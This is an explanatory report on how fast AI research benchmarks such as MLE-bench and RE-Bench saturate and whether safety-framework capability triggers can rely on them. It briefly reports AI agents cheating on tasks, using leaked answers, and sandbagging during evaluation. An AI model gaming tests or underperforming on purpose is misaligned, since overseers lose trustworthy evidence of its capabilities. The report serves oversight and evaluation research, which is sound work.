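# How fast AI research benchmarks saturate, and whether warning triggers can rest on them

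## Research task suites, warning triggers and what saturation means

A research task suite is a fixed set of machine-learning research or engineering tasks on which evaluators score AI agents, often against human experts who attempt the same work. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it open files, write and run code, read the output and try again. Researchers built these suites to find out how much of AI research AI systems can already do. Between 2024 and 2026, agents went from low scores to expert-level or near-perfect scores on several suites.

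Governments and developers care whether AI can do AI research because automating that research could speed up everything else in AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that defences against one generation of models may not hold against the next if it arrives much sooner, and that researchers may understand the new models less well, which raises the risk of losing control of them. A capability trigger is a rule meant to give warning of this in time. It requires a response, such as a report, an outside audit or tighter security, when measured AI ability reaches a certain level. Research task suites are the obvious tests to use for such a rule because they measure something close to the ability in question.

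### What a task suite contains

Each task gives the agent a concrete job. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across several benchmarks, describes one example, CORE-Bench Hard. The agent receives the code of a published scientific paper and must install the software it depends on, run it, and answer questions about the paper from the output and figures.

A computing budget limits the time, hardware or money that the agent may spend, and it can determine the result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent diagnosed and repaired an obscure software fault and computed the right value, but failed because its 2,700 seconds ran out before the evaluation software collected the answer.

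The scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, can greatly affect the model's score. When Nadgir and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting under two scaffolds, it solved 94.9% of the tasks with one and 51.3% with the other. A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and a trigger that specifies only the model leaves much of the measurement undefined.

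A grader decides whether the agent succeeded by checking its answer against a stored one, running tests on its code, or having a person or another model mark the work. Graders make mistakes, and agents sometimes reach the right answer without doing the work, for instance by reading it from a results file that the original researchers left among the code. Both problems weaken construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability the test's designers meant to measure. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, also weakens it. Some designers guard against contamination with a held-out task set, which they keep secret from developers and out of training data until they run the test.

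The human baseline is the score or time that human experts achieve on the same tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the number. For example, Righetti's essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) mentions a biology test on which AI systems did much worse than PhD-level researchers, but the researchers could use tools and the systems could not. Some suites measure tasks by how long they take skilled humans and report a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

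### Thresholds and the tests that stand in for them

A trigger's threshold is a written description of the level of ability the trigger is meant to detect, and it is separate from the test used to detect it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets one threshold for AI self-improvement at a model whose impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. A model at that level requires stricter security controls. No task suite measures this impact directly, and the company's evaluations only indicate that a model may have reached the threshold.

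Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes more explicitly between dangerous capability levels and the warnings that a model is approaching them. Its "critical capability levels" describe the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm. Its "early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to those levels. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds may draw on test results, expert judgement and other information.

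The gap between a threshold's wording and the test used to check it has several sources. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, useful because evaluators can measure it more easily than the risk itself. A suite score is in turn only a proxy for capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to establish definitively that a model has reached one. Adding numbers to a threshold does not solve this problem. Anthropic once defined a dramatic acceleration in AI progress quantitatively, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down because it had not indicated how it would measure such an acceleration.

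*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts define and agree on thresholds while they design the evaluation, because people will argue about anything the wording leaves open once a result has come in and money depends on it.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Righetti points out that failing any one of a series of dangerous-capability tests suggests that a model is safe, while passing only moves the argument on to the next test. He uses biological weapons as his example. If a model answers expert-level virology questions, sceptics can reply that knowledge is not laboratory skill, so the developer tests whether the model can debug a faulty laboratory protocol. Even if it passes that test, a layperson might not know what to ask, or might lack the manual skill to carry out the advice, so the developer needs another test.

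Failing a rule-out test shows that a system lacks the dangerous ability, but passing it does not show that the system has it. A rule-in test would have to be so close to the dangerous activity that passing it shows the system has the ability. Righetti's hypothetical example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet.

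| | The system fails | The system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test (easier than the dangerous activity) | Good evidence that the ability is absent, if the evaluators got the best out of the system | The ability may or may not be present |
| Rule-in test (about as hard as the dangerous activity) | Little: the system may be far from the threshold or just short of it | Strong evidence that the ability is present |

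Research task suites mostly belong in the top row. Their tasks are short, well specified and automatically gradable, and a research job is none of these. An agent that cannot do the tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher, but success on them doesn't show that an agent can choose a problem worth working on.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats success as conclusive and as a lower bound on what a system can do. This is compatible with the doubt about thresholds, because success proves that the system can do the task in the test, and the doubt is about whether doing that task means the system has reached the threshold.

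A model's failure on a suite needs more careful interpretation than the table's first cell might suggest. A weak scaffold can make a capable model fail, as the 51.3% for GPT-5.4 illustrates, and OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions, among the problems it is studying. For weapons and hacking, Google acknowledges that outsiders may also work harder at drawing out a model's abilities than the developer did when testing it. Google does not expect this for AI research, where no outside group is likely to try harder than the company. Failure on a research suite is therefore somewhat more reassuring than failure on a biology test, provided the developer used its best scaffold.

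What should happen in the top right cell is disputed, and it depends on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who would make developers provide evidence that it is safe. Companies have sometimes taken an approach closer to the second. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, as crossing the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons on a precautionary basis, because tests could no longer rule out that ability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 in a similar way. Under such a rule, developers must act once they can no longer show that a model is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

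### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together for statistics to separate reliably and approach the highest score the benchmark seems to permit. If the scores bunch together well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new type of model may spread them out again. On the paper's index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

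People also use "saturation" more loosely, often to mean that AI systems have reached human level. But a test can still separate systems that have all overtaken the experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, Anterola and colleagues put the best models at about 52% and the expert baseline at about 22%, which leaves plenty of room for scores above the experts'. Another meaning is a score at or near 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) marks saturation at 90%, though it also measures the spread of scores among models of the same period. A fixed percentage can mislead in either direction. Errors in the answer key or unsolvable tasks may keep every system below 100% permanently, and on a short suite, chance variation hides the differences between systems well before scores approach 100%.

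A suite of 39 tasks, the size of CORE-Bench v1.1, shows how early this happens. Suppose an agent solves 38 of them, or 97.4%. The 39 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the designers might have chosen, and what a regulator wants to know is the agent's success rate on such tasks in general. The Wilson interval estimates the range for that rate. With *n* tasks, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

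( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For 38 out of 39, this gives a range of about 87% to 99.5%. For 36 out of 39, or 92.3%, it gives about 80% to 97%. The two ranges mostly overlap.

The more familiar textbook formula, which relies on the normal distribution, fails here. For 38 successes out of 39, it gives an interval whose upper limit is above 100%. For 39 out of 39, the interval has zero width, which would imply that the agent never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests the alternatives on simulated data and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small test sets. A 95% confidence level means that if the test were repeated many times with fresh samples, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

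Overlap is only a rough guide, because both agents attempted the same tasks and a better comparison pairs them task by task. In the case most favourable to the stronger agent, it would have solved two tasks that the weaker one missed and missed none that the weaker one solved. Even then, the difference would not be significant, because two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, even a perfect score of 39 differs significantly, at the usual 5% level, only from scores of 33 or lower, so scores of 34 (87%) and above are statistically indistinguishable from it.

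Real results look similar. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at medium effort with caps of one, three, six and nine helper agents, and it scored 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4%, respectively. There is no sign in these scores that the cap affected performance.

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea into an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, call the result *R*, and compute exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. If the best and fifth-best models scored 38 and 36 out of 39, the index would be about 0.84, which they class as high saturation. That figure uses their default setting, which counts a test set as smaller than it is so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. With the full count of 39 tasks, the index falls to about 0.34, or moderate. They found that the ranking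 of benchmarks hardly changes between these settings, but only 18% of benchmarks keep the same label. A rule-maker could use the index to see which tests are saturating soonest, but should hesitate to write its cut-offs into law.

A trigger needs discriminating power, the capacity to separate systems that differ in the relevant ability, at the level where someone has to make a decision. It does not need to rank the leaders, so a suite may still be good enough to clear a much weaker model even if the best five agents tie on it. A suite that does separate the leaders may be useless for a threshold about original research if the differences in score reflect skill at installing software.

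### How a trigger fails

A trigger based on a rule-out test can fail by firing before the danger exists. The test is easier than the threshold, so some early firing is unavoidable if the trigger is to give any warning. But if the gap is wide, developers pay for safeguards against an ability that no model has, and people are less likely to believe the next alarm. Google's framework lets the company move an alert threshold if a model reaches it while its abilities remain distant from the critical level and Google judges the risks acceptable. This is a reasonable fix, but it lets the company that must respond to the alarm decide whether the alarm was premature.

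A trigger can also fail after models have passed it, because every stronger model passes too and the result doesn't show how much stronger it is. Anterola and colleagues make this point about expert-level performance on the virology test, which models already have and which therefore "does no triggering work on its own". That test is not saturated, so a higher pass mark could solve the problem. A saturated suite has no higher mark to set, so only a new or harder test will help. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing, concludes more generally that to estimate correctly how dangerous a system is, testers need high sensitivity at every level of danger it might plausibly have reached. Rules that name fixed tests are poorly suited to meeting this requirement. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn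 that governments often cannot update a list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go stale, and that the worst case is saturation of a flawed test, because it creates false confidence that the question of capability is settled.

The same suite can fail in both ways, one after the other. In 2024, Righetti warned that AI systems might soon match experts on every dangerous-capability test that existed at the time, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too thin to justify costly measures. A trigger based on such a test would go from being premature to being obsolete without anyone having acted on it.

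## MLE-bench and OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

Kaggle is a website that runs machine-learning competitions. An organiser posts a dataset and a prediction problem, such as how quickly an mRNA vaccine degrades, and teams compete to make the most accurate predictions. MLE-bench is a suite of research tasks in which AI agents attempt 75 Kaggle competitions that have already finished. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built it at OpenAI and suggested it as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has since replaced the original version in its own assessments, along with other tests it used for its AI self-improvement threshold.

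### How an agent wins a medal

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, excluded those that Kaggle vets less rigorously, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to current engineering work. They estimated that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer today would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the 75 competitions they selected, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

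Kaggle ranks entrants on test data whose answers it hides, often even after the competition ends. For most competitions the researchers therefore had to build a new test set, usually by setting aside a tenth of the public training data. To check that the new test set resembled the original, they confirmed that each competition's example submission scored similarly on both.

The agent receives the problem description and the remaining data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). It must train a model and submit that model's predictions, and may not write down answers from memory. It can use a server to check whether its file is valid, but cannot see its score. Grading code then compares the result with a saved copy of the human leaderboard and awards the medal that a person with that score would have won. Bronze or better goes to the top 10% in competitions with at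 least 1,000 teams and to the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. The benchmark's headline score is the share of attempts that win any medal. In October 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, reached 16.9%.

Kaggle's problems and many winning solutions are public, so models may have trained on them. GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of one well-known Kaggle dataset when given the first few. Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether such training affected GPT-4o's results on the benchmark. They first measured how much probability the model assigned to the text of each competition's page and its most popular discussion posts, since models tend to assign more to text they have trained on. They found no correlation between this probability and performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make the competitions hard to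 recognise. GPT-4o scored 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. These results suggest that crude memorisation did not inflate GPT-4o's scores, but the researchers do not guarantee the same for later models.

They also tested what extra resources would buy. For repeated attempts, suppose an agent has made *n* runs at a competition and *c* of them won a medal. The chance that at least one of *k* runs drawn at random won a medal is

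1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaged over the competitions, this chance rose for o1-preview from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's score with one. The measure is generous, because the grader picks out the winning attempt, whereas an agent working alone would have to recognise it.

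More time helped less, raising GPT-4o's score from 8.7% with 24 hours per competition to 11.8% with 100 hours. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs the researchers read, the agent never tried to use it.

### From 17% to 61%

The public *MLE-bench* leaderboard lists o1-preview's first result at 17.1%. By April 2026 the best score was 61.3%, excluding agents that exploit known leaks of the answers. Two agents had reached that score, PiEvolve in January and MLEvolve in February, both running mainly or wholly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Models, scaffolds and computing budgets all changed in the sixteen months between o1-preview's result and MLEvolve's, but some pairs of entries differ mainly in one of these.

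| What changed | What stayed the same | Earlier or lower score | Later or higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-4o to o1-preview | AIDE scaffold, 24 hours | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Model: o1-preview to o3 with GPT-4.1 | R&D-Agent scaffold, 24 hours | 22.4% | 30.2% |
| Scaffold: AIDE to R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 24 hours | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Scaffold: Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | 43.6% | 59.6% |
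| Running time: 12 to 24 hours | PiEvolve scaffold, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 61.3% |

The comparisons are rough. The R&D-Agent entries are three months apart, so its developers may have improved the scaffold as well as changing the model. Running time is only part of the computing budget, and the leaderboard does not list how much text each agent generated. Nobody has entered a recent model with the 2024 scaffold, which would best isolate the model's share of the gain.

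Still, scaffolds account for a large part of it. In the original experiments, GPT-4o scored 8.7% with AIDE, which its developers built for Kaggle competitions, and 0.8% with a general-purpose scaffold called MLAB. Chan and colleagues found that agents in the general-purpose scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its answer until time ran out.

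The Famou-Agent result poses the biggest problem for a warning trigger. Between October and December 2025, the agent's MLE-bench score rose by 16 points while its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed the same. A developer that had tested the model only once, before release, would have underestimated what it could later do on the benchmark. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework accounts for this by treating any one-time test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

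The highest score is 77.8%, from an agent called Disarray that combines four models, but its developers acknowledge that it uses leaked test answers. The leaderboard's maintainers list four competitions in which the files given to the agent reveal answers. In one, the agent must predict whether strangers on the internet will give someone a free pizza, and a field in the data names the giver if there was one. Four competitions out of 75 are worth at most 5.3 points, so leaks cannot explain all of Disarray's 16-point lead unless other competitions have them too.

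The maintainers have postponed repairs because changing the tasks would invalidate the scores already on the leaderboard. They plan to fix the problems together in a second version and label scores by version. A regulator that tied a duty to a score on this suite would also have to choose between keeping the flawed tasks and losing the ability to compare new scores with old ones.

By the statistical definition, the original suite was not yet saturated in April 2026. On the 15 hardest competitions, the best agents without known leaks won medals about 42% of the time. The easier tasks were much closer to their limit, at about 80%. But the newest models on the leaderboard date from late 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't show how close newer models are to saturating the suite.

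### What a medal is worth

An agent that scored near 100% on MLE-bench would have a breadth that almost no human has shown, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. A medal in a single competition means much less. Kaggle requires five gold medals for its Grandmaster title, and o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench while winning no medal in five out of six competitions.

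Chan and colleagues caution against taking that comparison literally, partly because agents often have newer methods than the original entrants had. At least two of the competitions date from 2013. The human entrants, however, often had weeks or months to work. The human baseline is therefore whoever entered, with the tools of the time. In a small competition, an entrant can win a bronze medal without finishing in the top third. In three of the competitions, the best and median human scores are almost the same, so a tiny improvement can decide whether an agent wins a medal.

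The gap between a competition and research is larger still. A Kaggle organiser states the problem, cleans the data and chooses the measure of success before the competition starts. AI researchers may start with an unclear problem, and they have to find suitable data and a sensible measure themselves.

MLE-bench tests skills that researchers need, including preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly, so it is a reasonable rule-out test. In 2024 its designers suggested that a model able to solve a large fraction of the tasks could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Even if they were right, such a model might not be able to do a research engineer's job, which is closer to what OpenAI's threshold describes.

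### The High and Critical levels

Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Self-improvement was then part of a wider category called model autonomy. Version 2, from April 2025, made self-improvement a separate category with two levels.

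A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its help is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. The Critical level is full automation of AI research and development, and either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At the four-week pace, a company that relied on the lagging indicator might develop three new generations of models before it recognised that it had crossed the threshold.

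At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At High, the framework requires only security controls that meet its High standard. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra already need those controls because both reach High for biological and chemical risks. As the framework is worded, a finding of High self-improvement would seem to require no additional safeguard for either model. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI has a strong incentive to avoid the finding, but it also means that the first warning would change little.

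To help decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI runs automated tests. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which the model may have reached that level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the results with all the other evidence and can ask for deeper investigation. It then sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

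### New tests for the same threshold

The first models assessed under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI placed both below High in self-improvement. After changing its tests, it also placed GPT-5.6 below High in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, explains that the tests changed because some had problems and because OpenAI wanted realistic tasks that newer models could attempt from start to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) kept the new tests, and a later appendix added results for two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

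| Test | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI's reason for the change, or what the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Dropped | Not used | Not used | It was becoming saturated |
| OPQA | Dropped | Not used | Not used | Some problems were unsolvable under test conditions |
| MLE-bench (2024) | Replaced | Not used | Not used | Some tasks were saturated or gave little information |
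| MLE-Bench Revised | Added | Kept | No result reported | Machine-learning engineering in 72 competitions |
| Internal Research Debugging | Added | Kept | Reported | Finding real faults in OpenAI's experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Added | Kept | Reported | Writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Added | Kept | No result reported | Speeding up the training of a small language model |
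| PostTrainBench Lite | Added | Kept | No result reported | Improving an existing model by further training |

The debugging test comes closest to the work that the High level describes. It contains 41 faults from real OpenAI experiments, and each took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Six further tasks test whether the agent can rediscover misbehaving models or defective training environments without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, because it involves searching through a lot of information but needs no new infrastructure.

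NanoGPT is much narrower. The agent gets one GPU and must train a small model to a target quality as fast as it can. If the original code takes time *t*₀ and the agent's version takes *t*, the score is (*t*₀ − *t*)/*t*₀, with negative values counted as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast as the original. A score of 100% is impossible because training would have to take no time. OpenAI acknowledges that success on such a small training run does not show that an agent can design and manage a frontier-scale one.

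PostTrainBench Lite has a lower ceiling. The agent has five hours to improve one of three small open models on one of four benchmarks. Its score is the improvement it achieves divided by the difference in performance between the starting model and a reference version that has had further training. Any agent that matches or surpasses the reference gets full marks, so the test can stop distinguishing between agents while they are still improving.

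In its revision of MLE-bench, OpenAI kept the most informative competitions and added new ones from 2025 and 2026. It also gave agents up to three chances to see their score on the test data and improve their solution. OpenAI now ranks the agent's solution among a range of good solutions instead of using human medals to determine the result. Software generates these solutions using a large amount of computing on each problem.

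This solves the problem of comparing a modern agent with a human entrant from 2013. But a score now shows how an agent compares with other machine-made solutions rather than with people, even though the High level is defined by comparison with a human engineer. OpenAI also reports that the revised version is more informative than the original but closer to saturation, so it may not last long.

OpenAI has also combined results into a single recursive self-improvement index. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on this index. The tasks the article lists closely match the new suite: debugging research systems, optimising low-level code and training methods, running machine-learning experiments, and improving another model. There is no obvious way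 to convert the 16.2-point gain into the amount of help that a research engineer gives.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can read the threshold and see which tests OpenAI reports. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish its findings with every frontier release, although the framework allows it to summarise or redact them. Outsiders can also rerun the original MLE-bench, because its code is public, but one pass through the 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours. They cannot rerun the debugging test or KernelGen 1P, which depend on OpenAI's internal experiments and hardware.

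Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, and faults from OpenAI's own research are much closer to what the threshold describes than a pizza-prediction contest is. Making the tests private has probably improved construct validity but made the results harder to verify.

The Astra results show how much less readers can now verify. OpenAI reports a debugging score of 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 faults, and says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but does not state the threshold. The same system card gives the pass marks for its four High-level biology tests (31%, 54%, 80% and 36.4%) and explains which expert baselines they come from, so readers can see that Astra passed three of the four once OpenAI counted the model's refusals to answer as successes.

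The missing threshold matters because 41 tasks is a small sample. The Wilson interval for 32 out of 41 runs from about 63% to 88%. If the threshold is 95%, Astra is clearly below it. If it is 80%, one more solved fault would have put Astra above it, and the data could not show whether the model's general ability is above or below the threshold. The appendix adds to the uncertainty by describing Astra's performance on this test as below the *Critical* threshold. Both statements can be true, but without published pass marks an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI has two thresholds for the test or made a mistake.

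Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, complained that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card without an external evaluation. The independent evaluator METR judged that GPT-5.6 would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment bears on the Critical level but does not settle whether the model reached the High level. Astra's system card then reported outside tests for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

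Evidence from OpenAI's daily work may match the wording of the High level more closely than any of the test results do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded request. Post-training tunes a model for particular skills and behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the setup already existed and that Sol had adapted it and run the job. He still estimated that the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were each making more code changes and running more experiments.

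This is roughly the help a good engineering assistant would provide, but one successful job does not show that every researcher would benefit as much. OpenAI admits that its usage figures do not directly measure research progress. The baseline is also getting harder to observe, because researchers who use AI throughout their work can no longer show how productive they would be with 2024 tools.

The same difficulty has arisen with cybersecurity. After an incident involving OpenAI's models in July 2026, an expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold worked. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and supported the decision with detailed results, including results from two tests its own experts ran against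 real, well-protected software.

OpenAI handled a change of tests better in biology. When it retired two tests there with Astra, it reported their results one last time beside those of their replacements and described the faults it had found. For self-improvement, it ran some older models on the new tests, which lets readers compare models over time. But it did not report the new models' scores on Monorepo-Bench or OPQA, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a model that looked close to High on the old tests looks equally close on the new ones. Publishing both sets of scores for one release, with the pass mark for each test, would show this without revealing any private task.

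The forum post proposes replacing the Critical definition with a single external measure, under which OpenAI would halt development once an independent body found that a model's 50% time horizon had passed two months. This measure is easier to state than "generational improvement", for which the framework provides no measurement. But OpenAI reports that METR did not consider its time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because the model cheated on an unusually large share of the tasks. An independent evaluator would still need tasks that are long enough and secure enough against cheating to measure a two-month horizon.

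## RE-Bench and METR's time-horizon tasks

RE-Bench, which the evaluator METR released in November 2024, compares agents with experts who attempted the same tasks under a set time limit, whereas MLE-bench compares them with whoever entered a Kaggle competition. METR later combined RE-Bench with many other tasks to estimate time horizons, a measure that was supposed to stay useful after individual tests saturated. By early 2026, the best models were passing nearly all of RE-Bench and most of the larger collection.

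### Seven tasks and an eight-hour limit

RE-Bench contains seven research-engineering environments, each with working code, data and a goal. The work involves training models, analysing data and revising an approach when an experiment gives poor results. The score rises continuously with the quality of the result and is normalised to a reference solution. Human experts had eight hours per task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the tasks so that most experts could make progress in that time.

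CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, an entry in an online directory of benchmarks, reports that the agents of late 2024 levelled off after about two hours while the experts kept improving. A two-hour comparison therefore favoured the agents more than one of eight hours or longer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR saw the same pattern in other tests, where agents often finish simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder.

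One likely reason is that agents made much of their progress early, because they write code quickly, and then failed to use the remaining time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, examined 32 failed attempts by o1, an OpenAI model from the same period, and found that the agent had given up too soon in half of them. In 31 failed attempts by an older GPT-4 model, the most common problem was repeating an action that had already failed. More time does not help an agent that gives up or keeps repeating a failed action. The attempts came from METR's wider collection, so they are only indirect evidence about RE-Bench.

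A capability trigger based on a comparison with experts would have to specify the time limit. In late 2024, regulators could have reached different conclusions about the same agents depending on whether they allowed two hours or eight.

### From a continuous score to pass or fail

To include RE-Bench in their larger collection, Kwa and colleagues had to convert its continuous scores into passes and failures. An agent passes a task if it at least matches the average score of human experts' attempts at that task lasting seven to nine hours.

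Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a compilation of METR's published run logs, gives the share of attempts each model passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, passed 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed 97%.

With only seven tasks, even a perfect result is weak evidence about research engineering in general. If an agent passed all seven every time, the Wilson interval for its success rate on similar tasks would still have a lower bound of about 65%. Running each task many times does little to narrow this interval, because an agent that passes a task once usually passes it again. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that across METR's whole collection, repeated attempts all had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs. They would have expected about 60% if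 the attempts had been independent.

The pass mark also gives an agent that just matches the average expert the same credit as one that does far better, although RE-Bench's original scale can distinguish them. Opus 4.6 has therefore saturated the pass mark, but it may still have room to improve on the tasks. METR could recover some of the lost distinction by raising the mark to the level of the best human attempts or by going back to continuous scores, but neither change would make the tasks more like a research job.

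### How METR fits a time horizon

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Kwa and colleagues wanted one scale for both very weak and very strong models, so they measured each task's difficulty by how long it took skilled people. This let them combine tasks from different suites.

METR's first collection had 170 tasks, including 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. The rest were 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench tasks. For most tasks, the researchers paid professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive than an ordinary average to one very slow attempt.

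They then estimated how each agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes people time *t*, the fitted probability that the agent succeeds is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *h* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* determines how steeply success falls on either side.

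Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a ratio of five, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would pass 80% of tasks that take people 24 minutes. It would also pass 20% of tasks that take people ten hours, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The horizon refers to how long people take, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

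This scale covers models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with 110 minutes. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days. The measure is attractive to rule-makers because it has no built-in maximum, people outside the field can understand it, and a steady trend might let them estimate when models will reach a given level.

The measure still depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the collection, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that for an early GPT-4 model fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5 would have set off a three-hour trigger under the new version but not under the old one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days. METR notes that most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error,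 and suspects that the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the originals.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, evaluators need tasks that the agent usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. If an agent passes every task in a collection and the longest is 30 hours, a curve that crosses 50% at 100 hours fits the results about as well as one that crosses at 1,000, because there are no failures to fit. The scale has no maximum, but the results can't show where an agent falls on it beyond the length of the longest task.

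In version 1.1 of its task collection, METR more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, partly to avoid saturation. This helped at first, lowering the upper limit of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. But the collection still had few very long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports only five of 16 hours or more.

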